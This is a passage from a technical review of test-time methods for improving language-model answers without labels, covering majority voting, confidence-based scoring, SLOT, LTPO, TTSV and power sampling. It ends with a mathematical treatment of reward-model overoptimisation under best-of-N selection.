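The trained scorer is only slightly better than a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues drew eight samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and measured average accuracy on seven tests. Accuracy was 67.6% when the scorer chose the answer and 66.2% with the majority vote. Picking a correct answer whenever one was among the samples would have given 74.7%. Other openly available process reward models of similar size did worse than the vote.

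Returning the most common answer is known as self-consistency or majority voting. If $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$, the method returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if rollout $i$ gives the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight attempts to count the divisors of 196 give 9, 3, 3, 12, 9, 3, 9 and 3. The vote returns 3, which has half the votes, although the right answer is 9. One gets 3 by writing 196 as 14² and treating 14 as a prime. Voting works when wrong attempts go wrong in different ways, and it fails when a mistake is common enough to outnumber the right answer. High agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

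Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Shyamal and colleagues point out that it is of little use for writing code, where two correct programs may look very different, and that it ignores the reasoning that led to each answer. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids matching answers by comparing the model's internal states across samples early in the text and continuing only the most promising sample. The paper reports the same performance as full best-of-N with 70–80% less computation and no reward model.

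### Certainty about the next token

Entropy and self-certainty use the model's next-token probabilities, so they can score a single rollout. The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$. It is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Self-certainty, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists among the ways to choose a best-of-N answer without an external reward model, measures how far the probabilities are from equal. For a text of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, it is

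$$-\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V p_{t,j}\right)$$

This is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's distribution, averaged over positions.

The next table applies both measures to the three-token example from the beginning, in which the model wrongly prefers "7" to "2".

| Temperature | Probability of the wrong "7" | Entropy, in nats | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
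| 2 | 50.6% | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 0.44 | 1.04 |

As the temperature falls, both measures improve even though the model becomes more likely to make the mistake, because neither formula depends on which token is right. Certainty helps in choosing among answers only if the model tends to be more certain when it is correct, and steering towards certainty can make the model more certain without making it correct more often.

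Another common measure uses only the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{t,(j)}$$

where $p_{t,(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. A higher value is supposed to mean more confidence, because the runners-up are less likely. With $k = 10$, a model that splits its probability evenly among ten tokens scores 2.3. One that gives 99% to a single token and splits the rest among nine others scores 6.1. However, one that splits its probability evenly among 100,000 tokens scores 11.5, even though it has no idea what comes next. This may seldom matter in ordinary text, where a model rarely spreads its probability so widely, but it is a poor property for a quantity that a program tries to maximise.

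Shyamal and colleagues tested several such measures, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens, and found that using them to choose answers was often little better than choosing at random. Their scorer, trained on labelled rollouts, beat the best of these measures by up to 9.1 points in mathematics and 6.1 in coding.

### SLOT: fitting the question

*SLOT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a shift vector δ to the last hidden state, exactly where CarBoN does, but fits it to the prompt. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the prompt's tokens, the loss is

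$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log p_\delta(x_{i+1}\mid x_{1:i})$$

The program takes three optimisation steps, usually at a learning rate of 0.01, and then keeps δ fixed while the model generates its answer. The method requires no rollouts or scores. In a timing test on 30 questions, five steps added 7.9% to the total time.

Nothing in this loss favours correct answers. The gradient has the same form as CarBoN's, but with the prompt in place of the selected rollouts. The end-of-text token does not occur inside a prompt, so fitting lowers its logit, which tends to make answers longer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Hu and colleagues found that this token had the largest decrease of any. Words such as "think" and "reasoning" had the largest increases, probably because the prompt's template asked for that kind of response.

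With SLOT, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K rose from 57.54% to 66.19%. The share of answers in the required format also rose, so much of the gain may come from following the instructions. Some examples also show longer reasoning. When asked how much ten ducks eat per day, the original model gave their weekly total, while the model with SLOT divided it by seven. The low starting point left plenty of room for such improvements. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) reports 88.55% for the instruction-tuned version of this model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

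Hu and colleagues also tested twelve models on three harder sets of questions. On MATH-500, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points and averaged about +0.5. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by one to four problems out of 30 for eleven models and stayed the same for the twelfth. This pattern is consistent, but the results are sensitive to the settings. One model had a baseline of 26.7% on the same 30 problems. Its accuracy fell to 23.3% with one combination of step count and learning rate and rose to 40.0% with two others.

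### LTPO: raising confidence before the answer

Ye and colleagues change the model's input instead of its logits. Their method, latent thought policy optimisation (LTPO), adds up to ten placeholder tokens to the prompt and adjusts the vectors that represent them. At each step, usually 20 in all, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to these vectors $H$. It runs the frozen model once and computes the reward $R$, the average of $C_t$ at the placeholder positions. It then updates the vectors with a learning rate $\eta$:

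$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\,R\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

The model then writes one answer using the vectors that had the highest confidence. The search generates no text, so 20 steps took 1.86 seconds per AIME problem.

The update rule may contribute little. Since $R$ is always positive, every step moves the vectors in the direction of the noise, even when the noise lowered confidence. The steps are also tiny. With the paper's default settings of $\sigma = 5$ and $\eta = 0.005$, and a reward of about 6, the first update moves the vectors about a thousandth as far as the noise did. LTPO therefore seems to work much like trying 20 random changes and keeping the one with the highest confidence.

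The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much optimising the vectors contributes. All figures are percentages of correct answers. ASDiv-Aug is another set of elementary word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 76.88 | 48.60 | 79.58 | 6.67 | 0.00 | 42.35 |
| Placeholders, not optimised | 80.67 | 46.20 | 89.50 | 10.00 | 3.33 | 45.94 |
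| LTPO, one group of settings | 80.29 | 45.80 | 88.05 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 46.83 |
| LTPO, settings tuned for each test | 81.27 | 49.00 | 89.69 | 16.67 | 6.67 | 48.66 |

More than half of LTPO's 6.3-point gain over the ordinary prompt remains when the placeholders are left unoptimised. With the same settings for all tests, LTPO did slightly worse than the unoptimised placeholders on the three larger tests, and its higher average comes from solving one more problem on each AIME test.

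The larger gains in the last row required labels. Ye and colleagues tuned the settings for GSM8K and ASDiv-Aug on 200 training questions with known answers. For tests without training questions, they started from settings that worked on GSM8K and adjusted them. The final learning rates for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct differ by a factor of 500 between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It is hard to see what could have guided this adjustment except results on the test problems.

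Ye and colleagues also describe a failure on a MATH-500 problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 containing only the digits 0 and 2. The right answer is 2220, but LTPO returned 120, which contains a 1. The wrong solution had a confidence of 6.375 and the right one 4.781. They prove that a small step towards higher confidence increases correctness only if the gradients of confidence and correctness point in broadly the same direction. This is true almost by definition, and without labels, nobody can check whether the condition holds for a given question.

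### TTSV: lowering entropy over a test set

*Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025) places 20 trainable vectors, called test-time steering vectors (TTSV), before the prompt. It trains them to lower the average entropy of the tokens the model generates. It uses the same vectors for the whole test set, so it needs the questions in advance but not the answers.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4%, and the average over four mathematics tests rose from 30.8% to 48.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same average rose only from 26.1% to 26.6%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.2 points. Kang and colleagues had to use a much lower learning rate for Llama, because at the usual rate the entropy collapsed within a few steps and the vectors stopped learning anything useful.

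The large gains for Qwen probably come from general habits that help across questions. Kang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 39.4% to 68.4% with vectors shared by all questions, but only to 43.4% with separate vectors for each question. Vectors fitted to MATH-500 also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AMC23, a different set of competition problems, from 42.5% to 62.5%, almost as much as vectors fitted to AMC23 itself. This fits Sinii and colleagues' finding that a better opening word alone helps the same model considerably.

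A limit on answer length may explain another gain. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, improved from 51.8% to 60.2% on MATH-500, where it could write at most 3,072 tokens. Its baseline was higher, at 56.7%, on the much harder AIME 2024, where it could write 20,480. The shorter limit probably cut off many of its MATH-500 answers, and lower entropy may have helped by making them shorter.

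*Model Whisper* also compares against SLOT, but this is not an independent test of SLOT. The gains it lists for SLOT are identical to those Hu and colleagues reported, even though the two papers report different baselines for the same models.

### Which rewards a finite set of labels can teach

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies how many labels a program needs to choose good answers. Each response is either acceptable or not, and the true reward belongs to a known class of possible rewards. The base model gives an acceptable response to each question with probability at least $\gamma$. The training data consist of $m$ questions, each with $k$ labelled responses from the base model. For a new question, the program must pick an acceptable response from $k$ unlabelled ones.

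The answer depends on a quantity called the alignment dimension. Given $d$ pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same question, there are $2^d$ ways to mark one response in each pair as good and the other as bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which some choice of pairs has a matching reward in the class for every one of these markings. The paper proves that a program can learn to choose reliably from finite data if and only if this dimension is finite. If it is infinite, there are always pairs about which the training labels give no information, so the program can only guess.

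When the dimension is finite, the method learns to compare two responses, compares every pair among the $k$ candidates, and returns the one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, a good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only the other bad ones. For an error rate of $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

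candidates, plus a number of training questions that grows roughly as $k^2 d/\varepsilon$. At a 5% error rate, this means 13 candidates if the base model is right 30% of the time and 185 if it is right 2% of the time.

Choosing a good response can be easier than learning the reward. Suppose every question has a cautious response that is always acceptable and a bold one that is acceptable only on some questions, with no pattern. A program can't learn from any finite dataset when the bold response is acceptable, but it can return the cautious response whenever that is among the candidates. The paper also gives a class of rewards for which the usual procedure fails if the scorer learns a yes-or-no reward in advance and then applies it to the candidates. This result doesn't rule out graded scorers, such as process reward models, because a good ranking could be enough.

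The theory doesn't yet cover the data that most preference-trained reward models use. It requires each of several responses to be labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and doesn't show what a program can learn from choices between two responses with graded rewards.

Its lower bound also applies to methods that use no labels. If the alignment dimension is at least 1, some question has two responses, either of which could be the good one. The base model may give both with equal probability, and then its samples contain no evidence about which to choose. Self-consistency, SLOT, LTPO and TTSV can improve on guessing only when the model's probabilities are related to correctness, and checking whether they are requires labelled questions.

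## Can the model's own sequence probabilities replace the reward?

Besides its certainty about each next token, a language model provides a probability for every complete answer, and this can also serve as a score without labels. The corresponding target is the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability of each answer to a power $\alpha$ above one and renormalises:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_y p(y)^\alpha$$

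At $\alpha = 4$, the usual choice, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

The power distribution is a tilted distribution whose reward comes from the base model. Tilting multiplies $p(y)$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With the reward $r(y) = \beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)$, this factor is $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$ and the product is $p(y)^\alpha$. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses $\log p(y)$ as the reward, which gives $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, so $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$.

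### The difference from low temperature

Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it does so one token at a time and renormalises at every position. The power distribution renormalises only once, over complete answers. Suppose a model begins with token "a" 40% of the time, followed by only one possible continuation, and with "b" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations.

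| Complete text | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| "b" and any one of its three continuations | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Low temperature makes "b" more common because it is the more likely first token. The power distribution weights complete texts by their probability, and the text that starts with "a" is twice as likely as any other. Its samples therefore start with "a" 57% of the time, compared with 31% at low temperature. At $\alpha = 4$, the figures are 84% and 16%.

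Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the exact rule for the next token as the low-temperature rule with an extra factor:

$$p_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(y_t), \qquad \zeta(y_t) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[p(y_{>t} \mid y_{1:t})^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

Here $y_{>t}$ is the rest of the answer, and the average is over the ways the base model might write it. In the example, $\zeta$ is 1 after "a" and 1/3 after "b". The factor is large when the model can predict the rest of the text well, so the power distribution favours tokens that lead to predictable text.

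This preference helps if vague openings lead to bad reasoning, but hurts if there are many ways to write the right answer. If all three continuations of "b" are correct and the text starting with "a" is wrong, the base model is right 60% of the time and the power distribution only 43%.

### Sampling by repeated revision

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the power distribution as a target for reasoning problems. They sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method from the 1950s that repeatedly proposes a change and decides at random whether to keep it. With $\alpha = 4$, their program works as follows:

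1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ and keeps the new one with the probability given below.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

With $q(y' \mid y)$ for the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$, the probability of keeping the new text is

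$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha}{p(y)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

The unknown $Z_\alpha$ cancels in the first fraction. The second fraction corrects for texts that the model proposes too often or too rarely.

The formula simplifies because the model rewrites the text at temperature $1/\alpha$. Each new token then has the probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha / z_t$, where $z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^\alpha$ sums over the vocabulary. The token probabilities cancel, leaving the product of the $z_t$ along the new passage divided by the same product along the old one. Since $z_t$ is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the program favors passages where the model's probability was more concentrated. In the example with $\alpha = 2$, it always accepts a change from "b" to "a" but accepts the reverse one time in three, which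 gives "a" its 57% in the long run.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, used here to train the same models on MATH problems with known answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
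| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, GRPO did better on the kind of problem used in its training, and power sampling did better on programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO led by 1.0 and 3.6 points. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling led by 60 points on HumanEval, mainly because of a poor GRPO training run that made the model worse at programming. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of the gain on MATH-500 for every model.

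Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens. The total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length, because each revision rewrites more text when the answer is longer.

### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues avoid revisions by estimating $\zeta$ directly. At each step they take the eight most likely candidates and have the base model continue each one eight times. Dividing one noisy average by another biases the estimate, so they remove most of the bias with the jackknife, a standard correction that repeats the estimate with one continuation left out at a time. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8% on MATH-500 and took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings. However, a majority vote among 16 samples scored 78.9% in the same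 tests.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses particle filtering with 64 texts in parallel. The model writes at temperature $1/\alpha$, and the program multiplies each text's weight by $z_t$ at every token and resamples at intervals. The paper proves that sampling at this temperature is the only way, without looking ahead, to make the change in weight independent of the token drawn. The weights still become unequal because some texts pass through more uncertain positions than others. To slow this, the program raises $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Without this step, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.2% to 74.0%.

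With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling, and Metropolis–Hastings took 28.3 times as long. Power-SMC still generates 64 texts. The delay is short only because a GPU generating a single answer has plenty of spare capacity, and a server busy with other users' requests would have less.

Azizi and colleagues also report that Power-SMC beats GRPO on HumanEval by 22 points with this model, but the comparison probably mixes two set-ups. Their GRPO score, 56.1%, is identical to Karan and Du's, while ordinary sampling scored 64.0% in their tests and 32.9% in Karan and Du's. Differences in prompts or answer extraction can therefore affect scores more than the choice of sampler does.

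Two other groups keep the revisions but choose better positions for them. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title), note that a solution contains a few important decisions, such as which proof technique to use, and many tokens that carry them out. A random position usually falls after the decision, so the revision changes only details. They therefore rewrite mostly from positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped. When they resampled 16 times from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% at positions with almost no jump. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions, whereas with random positions it can grow with the number of tokens.

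They also ran the other samplers themselves, which gives a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 35.9% | 50.1% | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.3% | 68.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| Power-SMC | 69.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 68.1% |
| Estimates of ζ | 70.4% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 66.1% |
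| Revisions at random positions | 67.4% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 68.7% |
| Revisions at entropy jumps | 71.9% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 68.8% |

The best sampler gained about ten points over low temperature for the two Qwen2.5 models but less than three for the other two.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by skipping blocks in which the model is never very uncertain. In the remaining blocks, it proposes five revisions at once near the uncertain tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this was up to 12.6 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings running on the same software, with similar accuracy. The main results use whichever of four entropy thresholds worked best on each test. Choosing that threshold requires known answers, although accuracy varied little among the lower three. Guo and colleagues warn that in open-ended writing, high entropy often reflects freedom of style rather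 than an important decision.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that these samplers work by searching for likely text and do not approximate the power distribution. For Power-SMC they measured the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where the texts' weights $W_i$ sum to 1. It is 64 when all 64 texts have equal weight and 1 when a single text has all the weight. After each resampling it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the surviving texts had only six distinct openings among them. The likelihood of the results also hardly changed with $\alpha$, although a larger $\alpha$ should produce likelier text.

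They then replaced the weights with a simpler rule. The model writes 16 texts at low temperature, and every 64 tokens the program keeps the four most likely and copies them. This is best-of-N by likelihood with resampling, and it is not designed to sample from the power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, including that of a model that Talwar and colleagues trained to match the power distribution.

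| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
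| Model trained on the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

On the Qwen base model, the simple rule came within 0.6 points of Power-SMC, or three questions out of 500. The similar scores and the low effective sample size make it unlikely that the gains depend on accurate sampling, though similar scores alone don't prove that the two methods work the same way.

The case against Metropolis–Hastings is weaker. Talwar and colleagues argue that for large $\alpha$ the first fraction in the acceptance rule dominates, so the program only moves towards more likely text. But when the model proposes revisions at temperature $1/\alpha$, as Karan and Du's does, the second fraction exactly cancels the likelihoods in the first, leaving only the $z_t$. Ten revisions per block may still be far too few to explore the possible solutions.

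Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that careful sampling has a benefit beyond selection. They let best-of-N generate at least as many tokens as their own sampler and chose its answer by average log-probability. Their sampler outscored ordinary-temperature best-of-N in all six comparisons and low-temperature best-of-N in five. However, they compared it only with selection among finished answers. The rule that nearly matched Power-SMC also selects among partial texts, and nobody has yet compared that rule with revisions at entropy jumps.

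### Training a model to match the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues used training to test whether the target is good. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning with the reward $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)$ and the usual KL penalty. This training used no reference answers. The model always sampled at temperature $1/\alpha$, so the added weights only had to learn the effect of $\zeta$. They raised $\alpha$ in stages from 1.5 to 4.

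As with any tilted target, a falling training loss means the model is getting closer to the power distribution, but we can't tell how close it is because the normalizing constant $Z_\alpha$ is unknown.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained model did better than every sampler. It scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 35.8% for Power-SMC on GPQA. With Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH-500. The Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short, so it has no score.

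Short answers have an advantage because each token multiplies the probability of the text by a number no greater than one. An abrupt answer of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of 35%, while a careful solution of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has only 4.9%. The abrupt answer is 7 times as likely under the base model and more than 2,500 times as likely at $\alpha = 4$.

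The selection results point to the same problem. Choosing samples by total log-probability, as the power distribution ranks them, left the Qwen base model slightly below low temperature alone, while choosing by average log-probability per token raised it by four points. Karan and Du's samples, however, averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid the collapse because they don't converge. Models trained to follow instructions may be safer because that training teaches them how long an answer should be.

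Part of the collapse could also come from the training method. Minimising this form of KL divergence can concentrate a model's outputs on one kind of likely answer and exclude the others, so the exact power distribution might be less extreme than the trained model's.

### When likelihood tracks correctness

Huang and colleagues point out that sharpening a model's distribution in this way adds no information. It can still help, because finding a model's most likely answer is much harder than computing the probability of a given answer. The most likely answer isn't necessarily a good one, so this has to be tested. On MATH, they found that correct solutions from Phi-3.5-mini had noticeably higher likelihoods than wrong ones. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat taking the most likely token at each step.

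Their theory concerns how hard it is to find the most likely answer, $y^*$. If its probability is above one half, always taking the most likely token finds it, because each token of $y^*$ must then also have probability above one half, given the tokens before it. For less certain models, the difficulty depends on coverage, which they define as the average of $1/p(y^*)$ over questions. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this average, up to logarithmic factors.

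For long solutions this number can be enormous. If each of 600 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole text has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. Huang and colleagues therefore prove weaker versions of their results for answers that are only nearly the most likely. Such low probabilities may also be why methods that revise or prune unfinished texts find likelier answers than best-of-N does.

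Weighting rollouts by likelihood can give worse answers than a simple majority vote. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared the two methods using eight rollouts per question from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, physics and programming. The weighted vote gave each rollout the weight $p(y)^3$, which turns samples from the base model into an estimate of the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$. For programs, the paper measured agreement by similarity. The weighted vote did worse than the majority vote in seven of nine settings. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

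Their explanation is that right answers often come from several moderately likely solutions, and a single very likely wrong solution can outweigh them all once the program cubes the probabilities. In one setting, the average weight on correct answers rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the right answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. A lead of −7.2 is exactly what results if one rollout has all the weight on every question, because the lead is then +100 points on 46.4% of questions and −100 on the rest. With only eight long rollouts, the weighted vote therefore amounts to picking the most likely one, so the experiment tests that rule better than it tests the power distribution.

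The weighted vote did better than a single random rollout in seven of the nine settings, so likelihood usually carried some information about correctness, though less than agreement did. For Nemotron, likelihood was misleading on both mathematics and physics. On mathematics, the weighted vote was right 15.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a single random rollout.

Yang and colleagues also show that the same $\alpha$ changes some questions far more than others. For $\alpha$ close to 1,

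$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p[\log p(y)]$$

At $\alpha = 1.1$, the answer distribution moves by about 0.02 nats on a question where the answers' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and by about 2 nats where the standard deviation is 20. To even this out, a rank-based vote replaces each rollout's likelihood with its rank among the rollouts for the same question and stops increasing the weight near the top. It beat the ordinary vote in five of nine settings, by at most 1.5 points, and its largest loss was 1.0 points.

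## When does steering toward reward make the answers worse?

Putting more weight on likelihood made some models less accurate, because their most likely answers were often wrong. A trained scorer can also make answers worse, because the highest-scoring of many candidates is often overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As selection grows stronger, the scorer's proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward can level off and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

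### How quality can peak and fall

Let $u$ be an answer's percentile by proxy reward among the base model's answers. Suppose that its true quality is $u - 0.5u^{20}$. The term $u^{20}$ is tiny except near the top, so quality rises with the score for most answers. It reaches 0.84 at about the 89th percentile, then drops to 0.50 for the highest-scoring answers of all. Best-of-N returns percentile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, so its average quality is

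$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{0.5\,N}{N+20}$$

| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy percentile | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| Average true quality | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

As the number of samples grows, quality approaches 0.50, barely better than a single draw, even though the proxy reward rises steadily.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They could then track the gold reward as best-of-N or reinforcement learning increased the proxy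 reward.

For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed a simple curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the proxy,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose this form using results up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 32 samples (2.5 nats), it would disappear at about 60,000 samples (10 nats). These divergences come from the usual formula for best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives only an upper bound, but the bound is close to the true divergence for long, varied responses.

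Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer can let the model diverge, given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

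Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective but never causes it to lower true reward. True reward can fall only for other reasons, such as noise with occasional extreme values or a type of bad answer that the scorer consistently overrates.

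### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the selection strength beyond which the true reward falls even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. The strength is N for best-of-N, the mean $\mu$ for best-of-Poisson, and $1/\beta$ for soft best-of-N with a fixed number of samples. In the example above, the threshold is N = 7.8, so the best whole-number choice of N is 8.

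According to one theorem, as selection grows stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall throughout. The pattern can be identified by checking whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy at the lowest and highest percentiles.

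The theorem is false as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. If we add $0.5u^{400}$ to the quality in the example, so that the highest-scoring answers are good again, the average quality under best-of-N changes direction twice. It is 0.76 at N = 8, 0.67 at N = 64 and 0.87 at N = 1,024. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of selection. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises.

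The test for the four patterns can also fail. If quality at percentile $u$ is $1 - (u - 0.1)^2$, average quality falls from the start, from 0.76 at N = 1 to 0.62 at N = 2. The test would instead indicate reward hacking, because quality rises at the lowest percentiles and falls at the highest.

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the setting at which a little more selection neither helps nor harms. With $t(u)$ for the true reward at percentile $u$, the condition for best-of-N is

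$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example this becomes $1/(N+1)^2 = 10/(N+20)^2$, which gives the threshold of 7.8. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the returned answers. Selection should therefore grow stronger only until the higher-scoring answers among those returned no longer tend to be better.

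To solve these equations, HedgeTune needs both the proxy and the true reward for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the true reward could come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use, since this calibration happens only once. Steering therefore needs no labels, but choosing its strength requires either labels or a trusted substitute. HedgeTune also finds one setting for all questions, although the threshold may vary between them.

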